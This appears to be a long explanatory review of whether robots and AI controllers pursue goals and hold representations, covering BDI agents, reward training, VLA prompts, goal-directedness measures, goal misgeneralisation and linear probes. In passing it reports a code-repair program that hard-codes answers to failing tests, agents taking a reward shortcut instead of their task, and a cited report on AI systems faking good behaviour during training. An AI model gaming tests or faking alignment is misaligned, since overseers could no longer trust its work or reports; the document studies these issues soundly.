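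In this software, beliefs are stored information about the robot and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines desires as long-term goals and intentions as the goals that the robot is actively pursuing. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes how desires become intentions. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger and a condition. When an event matches a plan's trigger and the robot's current beliefs satisfy the condition, the plan becomes an intention. Each step in the plan is either an action or a smaller intention with its own plan.

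*Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes a mail robot programmed in Jason, a widely used BDI system. Suppose such a robot has the goal of taking a letter to room 12, with one plan that requires a clear corridor and another that requires a working lift. If it finds the corridor blocked, the first plan fails and the robot updates its belief about the corridor but keeps the goal, so the interpreter can pick the plan that uses the lift. This resilience was one reason for choosing BDI. If someone deletes the goal, nothing triggers either plan and the robot doesn't deliver the letter. An engineer can also print out the robot's goals and intentions at any moment, which makes its behaviour much easier to explain than that of a trained network.

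The mail robot was a research project. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe is a better example of explicit goals in the field. A program called Remote Agent controlled it during an experiment in May 1999. Ground controllers sent goals instead of a detailed sequence of commands, and Remote Agent drew up a plan, carried it out, and worked out the spacecraft's state from its sensors. When engineers simulated a thruster stuck shut, it switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster. Remote Agent was not strictly a BDI system, but it likewise separated what it had inferred about the craft, what it was supposed to achieve, and what it was currently doing.

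On an action-based theory of desire, the fact that one stored goal can outlast several failed plans counts in favour of saying that the robot has desires. It makes no difference that programmers call the stored goals "desires", because the robot would move in exactly the same way if they renamed the list "jobs".

### Reward in training

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines a proposal by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward. Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. This hypothesis is about how to describe goals, so even if it is true, a robot trained with a reward need not be trying to get that reward.

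The designers write the reward. In *Booster Gym* it is a weighted sum of terms for moving at the commanded speed, stepping with both legs in a regular cycle, and regularisation, which generally means discouraging jerky or wasteful movement. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come.

Liu and Li state that the critic, the reward calculation and the learning updates are used only in training. The finished robot keeps the controller, which receives sensor readings and a recorded motion to follow. In *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram walking robot, the critic also used information that the real robot couldn't measure or could measure only poorly. The deployed controller receives none of that information. If an engineer rewrote the reward after training to favour falling over, such robots would walk as before. By contrast, changing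 w in a planner can alter the next route.

Removing a reward term before training changes the result. Liu and Li wanted their humanoid to hold a nailgun with its palm 25 cm from a sloping roof, a distance they had measured on people doing the job. They compared several versions of the training in simulation, running each three times. When they copied the human motion and corrected only the height of the body or the position of the feet, the palm ended up about 11 cm from the roof and part of the hand went through the surface. When they also corrected the hand in the recorded motion, the palm was about 33 cm away. When they added rewards for keeping the right distance and staying out of the roof, the palm settled at 25.5 cm. Only that version passed the test, and it did so in all three runs.

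The same humanoid shows that inferring a robot's goal from its behaviour can be misleading. It walks up the roof, but Liu and Li did not reward it separately for making progress. It moves upward because the motion it tracks moves upward. In simulation, a controller trained only on a 17-degree slope completed all ten uphill walks at 17 degrees and none at 9 or 25 degrees, even though each test supplied a motion that matched the slope. A robot that wanted to reach the top would presumably have found the 9-degree slope easier than the 17-degree one.

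Some VLAs keep a trace of the reward when the robot is working. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained one such VLA on its own attempts at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. An attempt loses 1 point for each time step, plus a large penalty if it fails, so a success after 100 steps scores −100 and one after 150 steps scores −150.

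A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images and the command. Suppose it predicts −100, and ten steps later it predicts −80. The robot has lost 10 points in those steps, so its expected total is now −90, which is 10 better than before. This difference is the advantage. If the second prediction were −95, the expected total would be −105 and the advantage −5. The training software compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the network's text input. It always marks human corrections as positive.

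To get good performance from the finished robot, engineers put "Advantage: positive" in its input. These words prompt the kind of movement that accompanied them in training. They stay the same whether the robot is doing well or badly, and it has no score to raise, so they don't show that it is seeking reward. Amin and colleagues report that the full method more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on some of the hardest tasks.

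Training could still produce a system that cares about reward. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, agrees that goal-directed models trained this way don't necessarily have reward as their goal, but says it is natural to expect that they will learn goals "in the vicinity of" reward. That concern applies to systems capable enough to have goals about their own training, so it has little bearing on the controller in *Around the World*, which has two hidden layers of 128 units and turns sensor readings into leg movements.

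A few robots learn on real hardware. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid learned to build up a swinging motion while a second robot helped by amplifying or damping the swing. The reward depended on how strongly the humanoid was swinging, as measured by a force sensor. Here the reward affects what the robot does later, but only while the robot is still learning.

### The prompt of a vision-language-action model

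A VLA gets its immediate task from a prompt. With Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), for example, a person types "clean the bedroom". The network writes a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces one second of joint movements to carry it out.

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a successor that the company presented in April 2026, with a much more detailed prompt. This is how it might look for a robot peeling vegetables:

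| Part of the prompt | Example | Where it comes from when the robot is working |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | A person |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | A second trained network, or a person coaching the robot |
| Subgoal images | The scene as it should look soon | An image-generating network |
| Speed | 8000 time steps | A setting based on the faster recordings of the task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | A fixed setting |
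| Mistake | false | A fixed setting |
| Control mode | joint | A setting for the task |

A high-level network receives the command, the camera images and a list of earlier subtasks, and writes the next subtask. An image generator then uses the subtask and the current camera views to produce pictures of the near future, for example with the peeler already in the gripper. The pictures supply details that the words leave out, such as how to hold the handle. Each set takes about 1.25 seconds to generate, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The system requests new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't.

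The speed, quality and mistake labels are added to the input next. The speed label is the length of the whole job, and engineers set it to the 15th percentile of the recorded lengths for that task, which is faster than most of the recordings. The main network, which has about 5 billion parameters, combines all this with the camera images and the robot's joint positions and generates 50 steps of movement, or one second's worth on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer batch. Each step is a set point, which a simple PD controller turns into motor commands.

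The training data included failed and clumsy attempts, and people had scored their quality and marked the mistakes. When engineers ask for a 5 and no mistakes, the robot makes movements that resemble the best recordings, which is more modest than having high standards. Ai and colleagues also trained a version without these labels, and it did worse at laundry, espresso and box building, particularly in jobs completed per hour. In another test, with T-shirts and shorts, adding lower-quality recordings could make the unlabelled version worse, while the labelled one kept improving. The company ran these tests itself, on its own robots.

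The robot can still work without the subtask text or the pictures, because the training software randomly left out parts of the prompt so that the network would learn to manage without them. The subtasks matter more when the job is long and unfamiliar. Ai and colleagues report that simply telling the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, but a person could coach it through loading the air fryer with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The company then trained the high-level network to supply these intermediate goals, using the coach's instructions and no new recordings of movements. The robot did roughly as well without the coach.

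The intermediate goals in Helix 02 are harder to inspect. Figure calls them "latent goals", and because they are numbers, an engineer can't simply read what the robot is about to attempt. Goals written as text are readable, but a network may not act on them. Ai and colleagues warn that if robots always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the resulting model will often repeat it there regardless of the instruction, though π0.7 managed to reverse some such habits when instructed to. If a VLA has a strong habit, its training data may determine its goal more than the command does, and deleting the command might change its behavior very little.

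### Internal needs and curiosity

Some researchers build robots whose goals depend on the robot's own condition. These goals are modeled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar near a steady level. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) traces the idea of internal drives to the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that animals learn by reducing drives such as hunger. The survey compares a robot's energy level to human blood sugar, and mechanical damage to pain.

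*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a robot called Reachy with three needs: thirst, hunger and curiosity. Each need has a set point and a level that changes over time. The program finds the need furthest from its set point, and the robot expresses it with a two-syllable babble. The program works like a thermostat, except that it tracks several levels and has a rule for choosing between them. Without the needs, it would have no basis for choosing a motivation.

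Other designs use needs to generate a reward, so that the agent learns how to meet them. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) contrasts an agent that minimises deviations from an internal set point with the usual kind, which maximises an external reward. In a simple version, the drive is the sum of the squared gaps between each internal level and its set point, and the reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive. The same meal can therefore be good or bad depending on the agent's state, as it can for an animal. Suppose the set points for energy and water are both 10, and the agent's levels are 6 and 9. The drive is 16 + 1 = 17. If eating brings the levels to 9 and 8, the drive falls to 1 + 4 = 5 and the reward is 12. If energy started at 10 instead, the same meal would take the levels from 10 and 9 to 13 and 8. The drive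 would rise from 1 to 13, and the reward would be −12.

The designer chooses the set points and how much each need counts, but these needs could still be the robot's own. Evolution gave animals their hunger, and nobody thinks the hunger is any less theirs. A more important difference is that an animal that ignores its hunger will die, whereas Reachy's hunger could stay at its worst value forever without damaging the robot. Battery charge is a more convincing need, since a robot that neglects it stops.

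A built-in need can also lead an agent away from its work. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which software agents were rewarded for satisfying needs and could reset those needs with an easy action. They learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task. They settled for the reward this shortcut gave them, even though solving the task would have earned more, so they weren't maximising reward.

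A curiosity-based design rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations or encountering things it predicts badly. This can get a robot to explore without anyone specifying a destination, but an agent rewarded for prediction errors may stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. Here too, the designer decides what counts as new. Once the learning stops, the robot may keep exploring only because it learned to do so in training.

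There is no good evidence that any robot in a factory, in a warehouse or on the road chooses its work by such needs or by curiosity. The homeostatic and curiosity-driven systems described here are research robots and software agents. Sony's robot dog AIBO, sold as entertainment from 1999, is a partial exception because it came with programmed "instincts". The closest thing most working robots have to hunger is a low-battery threshold like the vacuum's, which an engineer can change by editing one number.

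## Testing whether a machine pursues a goal

A rock of the right size can block a pipe without trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to separate producing an outcome from aiming at it. The difference is easy to miss in robots because they mostly work in surroundings that suit them, where many controllers would get the same result. *Position* (2026) gives a similar case from software, in which two programs repair faulty code and both repaired versions pass every test. One program has fixed the underlying fault, while the other has only written in the right answers for the cases that were failing.

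Finding out what goal a machine is pursuing takes an experiment. A researcher changes the situation so that the suspected goal and other possible goals would lead to different behaviour, then sees which goal the machine's behaviour fits.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists faced this problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. In the early 1980s, the British psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues distinguished the two with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press the lever, then made the food worthless to them, for example by making them ill after they ate it. When they gave the lever back, they supplied no food. A rat that was pressing because it expected the food now presses less, but if the sight of the lever triggers the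 movement, the rat keeps pressing out of what psychologists call habit.

Withholding the food during the test matters because the rat could otherwise learn from the bad result and stop. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing for a food that had made them ill, as long as none arrived. When pressing produced the food again, some pressed less, as one would expect if the food was punishing a habit. Even in the test without food, the rats went less often to the tray where it used to arrive. The illness had therefore put them off the food, and the same animals had one habitual behaviour, pressing, and one goal-directed behaviour, going to the tray.

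The amount of training also matters. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this discovery to Dickinson's colleague Adams. In Adams's 1982 experiment, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was worthless, but rats that had made 500 didn't. Before the food lost its value, an observer might have seen no difference in kind between the two groups.

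A good devaluation test also has to rule out a general loss of appetite. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse could drink for 45 minutes before the test. On one day it got the flavour it had earned by pressing, and on another day a different flavour. It drank about as much both times, so any difference in pressing had to come from the value of the earned flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

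A second test keeps the food's value the same but breaks the link between pressing the lever and getting food. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, the experimenter starts delivering food whether or not the animal presses. If the animal then presses less, it had been keeping track of what pressing achieved. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed only if it responds to changes in both the outcome's value and the link between action and outcome.

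*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for an artificial agent. An experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. In both cases, the experimenter then tests the agent without feedback. Neither method works on most robots, because a finished controller no longer receives a reward and many controllers have no language input. The experimenter has to make the outcome useless in a way the robot's sensors can detect.

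### Three formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to define goal pursuit precisely enough to calculate it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on Dennett's stances and compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. Each type of description gives the observed behaviour some probability. If both start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

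probability of agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and D is its probability averaged over all the candidate rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable if it was an agent pursuing a goal as if it was a device following rules, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9%. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it needed only 36. When it ran in circles or turned at each wall, it was far more probable that it was a device.

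The calculation considered only the four balloons as candidate goals, so it could not test whether the wall-follower wanted to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and call the probability subjective. They treat the thermostat, which follows one short rule, as a borderline case.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the well-placed rock as an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, provided it could find out about the change. The rock isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

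Their example is a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right 90% of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time, choosing right gets the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese should then learn to choose left, while one that steps right out of habit will keep doing so.

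A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most controllers trained by reward the same way, because the training process would adapt if actions had different effects, but the finished network generally wouldn't. By this definition, much of a robot's apparent pursuit of goals should be attributed to the engineers and their training software.

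MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. Since a system may pursue its goal badly, the observer considers imaginary systems at every level of success. At each level, the observer uses the one that behaves as randomly as possible while still succeeding that often, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. For one decision, the score is

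MEG = average of log(predicted probability of the actual choice) − log(1 / number of options)

at whichever level of success predicts best. For a series of decisions, the observer adds up the terms.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average natural logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

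A machine's behavior provides less evidence that it is pursuing a goal when the goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal in a small simulated grid, the agent's score for pursuing the goal fell, even though the agent still acted optimally.

### A vacuum and its dock

Suppose a robot vacuum returns to its dock whenever its battery runs low. Its goal might be to reach a particular place, to reach the dock, or to recharge. As long as the dock works and stays in the same place, all three goals would lead to the same trips.

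An experimenter can test whether a robot vacuum is heading for its charging dock or just the dock's usual location by moving the dock to another room. If the vacuum drives to the old spot and stops, the location better explains its behaviour. If it goes on to search until it finds the dock, the dock is the better explanation.

To make docking useless, the experimenter can tape over the charging contacts and leave the infrared signal on. Only the vacuum's later returns to the dock are informative, because before the first it has had no chance to detect that its battery isn't filling. The rat likewise had to fall ill before the experimenter could learn anything from its pressing. If the program contains only the simple docking steps described earlier, the vacuum will go back to the taped dock every time, even with a working dock in the next room. Its engineers wanted it to stay charged, but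 nothing in the program checks whether docking charges the battery.

Charging the battery by hand, like letting a rat eat its fill, is a bad test, though it seems simpler, because it removes the low voltage that triggers the docking routine. The vacuum would then stop docking whether or not it was pursuing a goal. The mouse experiment avoided this problem by using two flavours. With the vacuum, the experimenter can use two docks, one taped and one working, while the battery is low.

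Suppose the vacuum has had a chance to learn which dock works but always picks the nearer one, which works on half of the trips. Its MEG for the goal of getting charge is 0, the lowest possible score, because it does no better than a coin toss. Its MEG for the goal of reaching the nearest dock, measured on the same trips, is 0.69 per trip, the maximum for a choice between two options.

### Goal misgeneralisation

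A trained controller can also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally, in video games, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one game, CoinRun, a trained network controls a character that starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the character still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

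To test whether the character was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made a wall it could pass through. It kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "reach the wall". The critic network used in training, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two networks trained together on the same reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

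In another game, the researchers trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The target's color and shape had always appeared together in training, just as the sponge had always lain on a blue mat.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk as greatest when situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute are very rare in training but common afterwards. Adding such situations to training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

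A machine that fails when its goal moves may have lost its skill rather than pursued the wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a controller that was a decision tree people could read. The goal had always been in the top right corner, and people could see from the tree that the controller would not cope with a goal elsewhere. When the researchers moved the goal, the controller got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues applied the agent-or-device calculation to similar cases in a grid. They found a probability above 99.9% that a system reliably going to the goal's old position was an agent, and about 7% for one that got stuck.

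### Moving a robot arm's target

These were simulated game characters. The closest tests on robot controllers move the target while the arm is working. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen controllers in simulation, mostly VLAs and world-action models. It ran each case twice, with identical movements until the gripper came near a chosen object. One of the two runs included a change, such as to the camera angle or the position of the target. Over all the types of change, success fell by 11 to 25.7 percentage points. When the target or the receptacle moved, it fell by 21.2 to 52.4 points.

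Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 79.7% of undisturbed runs overall, and moving the target or receptacle lowered its success rate by 24.2 percentage points. It probably adjusted to many of these changes, since a fixed sequence of movements would rarely have reached the new position. Other controllers adjusted much less, and some vision-language-action models will grasp at an object that is no longer there.

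Being caught mid-movement may not be the main problem. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten controllers in another simulator, introducing the same change either as an instruction began or while the arm was moving. The timing of physical changes, which include moved targets, had no detectable effect on success. However, progress made before the change could mask the harm of being committed to an outdated movement.

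A success rate doesn't show whether an arm that failed went to the old position or aimed for the new one and missed. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) measured where a world-action model predicted it would grip after researchers moved the target. The later in the movement the target was moved, the less the prediction shifted, and the average error rose from 23.4 mm to 136.1 mm. At first the prediction shifted in the right direction, but not far enough. How closely the controller follows the target depends on when the target moves, so neither "it wants the object" nor "it repeats a movement" describes this well.

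Evidence from physical robots is more limited. In a run described in *AIRoA-0* (2026), an arm was lowering a green part towards a green bin when a person pushed the row of bins aside, leaving a red bin under the gripper. The arm moved over and dropped the part into the green bin. *ARSTAG* (2026) presents recordings of an arm that grasps a brick or screw again after an operator moves it. Both accounts come from the systems' developers. The first covers a single run and the second uses selected recordings, so they show that the arms can redirect a movement, but not how reliably they do it.

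In these experiments, researchers moved the target but did not make the outcome worthless. To do that with the sorting arm, they could cut the bottom out of the green bin so that the parts fall to the floor in view of the camera. An arm that had only learned to match parts to bins would probably keep dropping them through the hole.

### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

The main objection to all these tests is that an observer can find a goal to fit almost anything, which extends the complaint about the lectern that "wants" to stay put. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that if goals can refer to a system's own actions, every system with fixed responses gets the maximum score. They suggest considering only goals about results in the world, such as the battery's charge, or penalising complicated goals.

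In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. Both get a MEG of zero for the goal of finding cheese. Zero is the highest score possible in that maze, so it doesn't rule out that a mouse is looking. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, because they describe MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

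It is harder to determine how specific a goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can swap the cheese or feed the mouse first, but any finite set of tests will leave several versions of the goal possible. In CoinRun, the wall provided evidence against the goal "reach the wall", but it couldn't distinguish "move right" from "move right until the level ends".

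Looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal states, but somebody must first decide which training examples count as goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language-model agent both by changing its environment and by reading its internal states, so that each kind of evidence can be checked against the other.

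Rajcic and Søgaard are right that these methods can't find a machine's one true goal without assumptions about which goals to consider. Their objection is weaker when the methods are used to compare goals named in advance. A person who thinks the vacuum wants charge has to predict that it will learn to avoid the taped dock, which can turn out false. A goal invented afterwards to fit the vacuum's past trips avoids this risk only because it doesn't predict which dock the vacuum will choose tomorrow.

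## What robots represent about their surroundings and themselves

A robot vacuum can learn to avoid a dock that doesn't charge it only if it can record internally that the dock doesn't work. In a hand-written program, an engineer can look up that record. In a trained network, researchers can easily find something that looks like a representation but has no effect on what the robot does.

### Maps that can be wrong

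A robot vacuum in an unfamiliar flat needs a map to work out its position, but it also needs its position before it can add anything to the map. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) handles both at once. The software uses the turning of the wheels to estimate how far the robot has moved. It predicts what the laser or camera should detect from the estimated position if the map is right, and adjusts the estimate until the predicted and actual readings match as closely as possible. Then it adds the new readings to the map. Small errors still build up, because wheels slip on rugs. If the estimate drifts by 1% over a 40 m loop, the software will place the starting point 40 cm from its original place on the map. When the robot gets back there and the readings match the old ones, the software measures the gap and spreads the correction over the whole loop.

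Many robots store the map as an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares and gives each one a probability that something is standing on it. The software usually does the arithmetic in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A square that the robot hasn't examined starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, which is a log-odds of 0. Suppose that a single laser detection would justify a probability of 0.7. Its log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, and the software adds this amount at each detection. After three detections the total is 2.54, and the probability has risen to 0.70, then 0.84, then about 0.93. When the laser passes through the square without hitting anything, the software subtracts. If a single miss would justify a probability of 0.4, each miss subtracts 0.41. So if somebody removes a chair that was standing in the square, the map still shows the square as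 probably occupied until the seventh miss.

The map can also be wrong from the start. A laser that hits a mirror can make a false room appear behind the wall on the map, and one that passes through a glass door can leave the door out. Adding log-odds treats every reading as independent evidence, so three reflections from the same mirror count as three pieces of evidence even though they share one error. The robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong too. If someone switches off a robot vacuum and carries it to another room, it may restart from its old position on the map and plan a route through a wall.

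These errors are why we call the map a representation. The scratches on a vacuum's bumper also carry information about the furniture, and a person could work out the height of the sofa from them. But the vacuum doesn't use the scratches, so they can't mislead it. It does use the map, as owners can check. Many vacuum apps let the owner draw a line on the map that the robot may not cross, and the robot will then turn round at that line even when nothing is in its way.

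### Predicting what road users will do

Robotaxis use maps of the streets, but they must also represent moving objects. Their makers keep the current software private, though published research describes the general design. Trained networks detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the sensor data, and a tracker records the position, speed and direction of each one. If a cyclist is 20 m ahead and pulling away at 5 m per second, the tracker predicts that she will be 20.5 m ahead a tenth of a second later. If the laser then measures 20.7 m and the tracker weights both figures equally, it records 20.6 m. If a van then hides her, the tracker can keep her entry for a while and move it forward at her last known speed. The car can therefore slow down for a cyclist its sensors aren't detecting, which is a good reason to say that the entry stands for her. The car's records can also be false. In 2023,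 a Cruise robotaxi's software wrongly classified a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side impact.

Another network predicts where each road user will go. It takes in the recent tracks, the lanes and the traffic signals, and produces several possible paths, each with a probability. It might give the cyclist a 70% chance of riding straight on, 25% of turning left and 5% of stopping. The planner then looks for a route that is safe and reasonably quick given all three, so even a 25% chance of a left turn may make the car hang back.

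Engineers often call a self-driving car's predictions of what people will do "intent prediction", but the car may not attribute intentions to anyone. Suppose a woman is running along the pavement towards a bus on the other side of the road. A human driver expects her to cross because she seems to want to catch the bus. The car's network may predict the same thing because people who ran near buses in its training recordings often crossed. If the bus's sign changed to "out of service", the driver would expect her to give up, but the network's prediction probably wouldn't change unless its recordings included enough similar cases.

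Some published designs come closer to attributing a goal. They first predict a likely endpoint for each road user and then fill in paths that lead to it. When a driver thinks that a woman is heading for the bus, an endpoint is at least part of what the driver has in mind. The other part is what she believes, for example that the bus is still in service or that the approaching car will stop. A network may learn that people looking at their phones step out more often, but it can learn this without representing what those people have failed to notice. So a robotaxi represents where people may go, and perhaps where they are heading, but this kind of design doesn't need to represent them as having minds.

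### Reading a network with linear probes

To look for representations in a VLA, researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal states. *Progress Probes* (2026), which uses one to monitor Physical Intelligence's π0.5 while it works, describes the steps. Researchers feed recorded camera images, joint readings and instructions into the controller and save the numbers that each layer produces. They label each moment with the fact they want to detect, such as whether the gripper is holding a bowl. Then they fit a weighted sum of the saved numbers to the labels, without changing the controller. If a layer had only two numbers, a and b, the probe might compute 2a − b − 1 and classify the moment as "holding" whenever the result is positive. Researchers keep probes this simple so that the probe can't do much computation of its own.

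Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, applied the method to OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters. They recorded five successful runs of each of ten simulated tasks, all of which involved picking up a black bowl from a place described in the instruction and putting it on a plate. The simulator supplied the labels, which covered 224 possible statements about objects, such as that the bowl is on the plate, and 12 about the action, such as that the gripper should now move towards the plate. They trained one probe for objects and one for actions on each of 33 layers, and tested them on runs not used in training. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers. They had expected facts about objects to show up in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern.

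An accuracy of 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, but they would have kept a statement that was true in 5% of frames, and a probe that always output "no" would be right about it 95% of the time. They report no such baseline. They also acknowledge that their scenes varied too little. Apart from the two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always carried a bowl to the plate. Since every run succeeded, a probe could have done well just by detecting how far through the routine the robot was.

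Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether the internal states of the same controller, OpenVLA, contain information about how the scene is about to change. OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded movements, and nobody trained it to predict what the scene would look like afterwards. They looked for information about change because the camera image is part of the network's input, so finding the present scene there would be trivial.

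They used 400 simulated episodes, 100 from each of four sets of tasks. OpenVLA turns each camera image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it. The probes had to predict the difference between the current embedding and the one 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps later, using internal states from four of the layers. The score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. These are the best probes' scores on test data:

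| Steps ahead | Long tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Scores rise with distance because so little changes in a single step that noise hides it. As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings alone, to measure what a probe could work out from the image without the rest of the network. Probes with access to the internal states did better in all 16 comparisons. The team also tested 123 probes against versions trained on shuffled data, and all of them did better. An early version of OpenVLA with less training showed little sign of the same ability.

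Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal "world model". Their results show that its internal states contain information about the near future that their probes couldn't get from the image summary alone. In 12 of the 16 cases the best probe received the embedding as well as the internal states, so the scores in the table measure what the two contain together. A simpler explanation is also possible. In these scenes the arm and whatever it is holding do most of the moving, so a network that has computed where to move the arm already contains much of the information about what will change in the picture. A world model in the usual sense would also cover movements the robot doesn't make, such as what would happen to the bowl if the arm swung left. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, include such movements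 in their theory, which describes how a physical quantity would change under a candidate series of actions. They point out that robots are harder to probe than language models because a robot's internal state affects its movement, which changes the scene and therefore the next internal state.

The main weakness of probes is that they may find information the network never uses. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could read the name of the requested object from two VLAs almost perfectly, although the robots usually went for a different object. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether the robot's movement changes too. Molinari and colleagues did not run this test, and say that averaging over the parts of the image prevented it.

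### Reaching for reflections

Another approach is to give a controller misleading evidence and see whether it makes the expected mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, put mirrors around simulated robot arms or gave the table a mirrored surface. They tested five controllers on eight tasks. Without mirrors, the controllers succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of attempts. With mirrors, their success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, averaged over three mirror arrangements.

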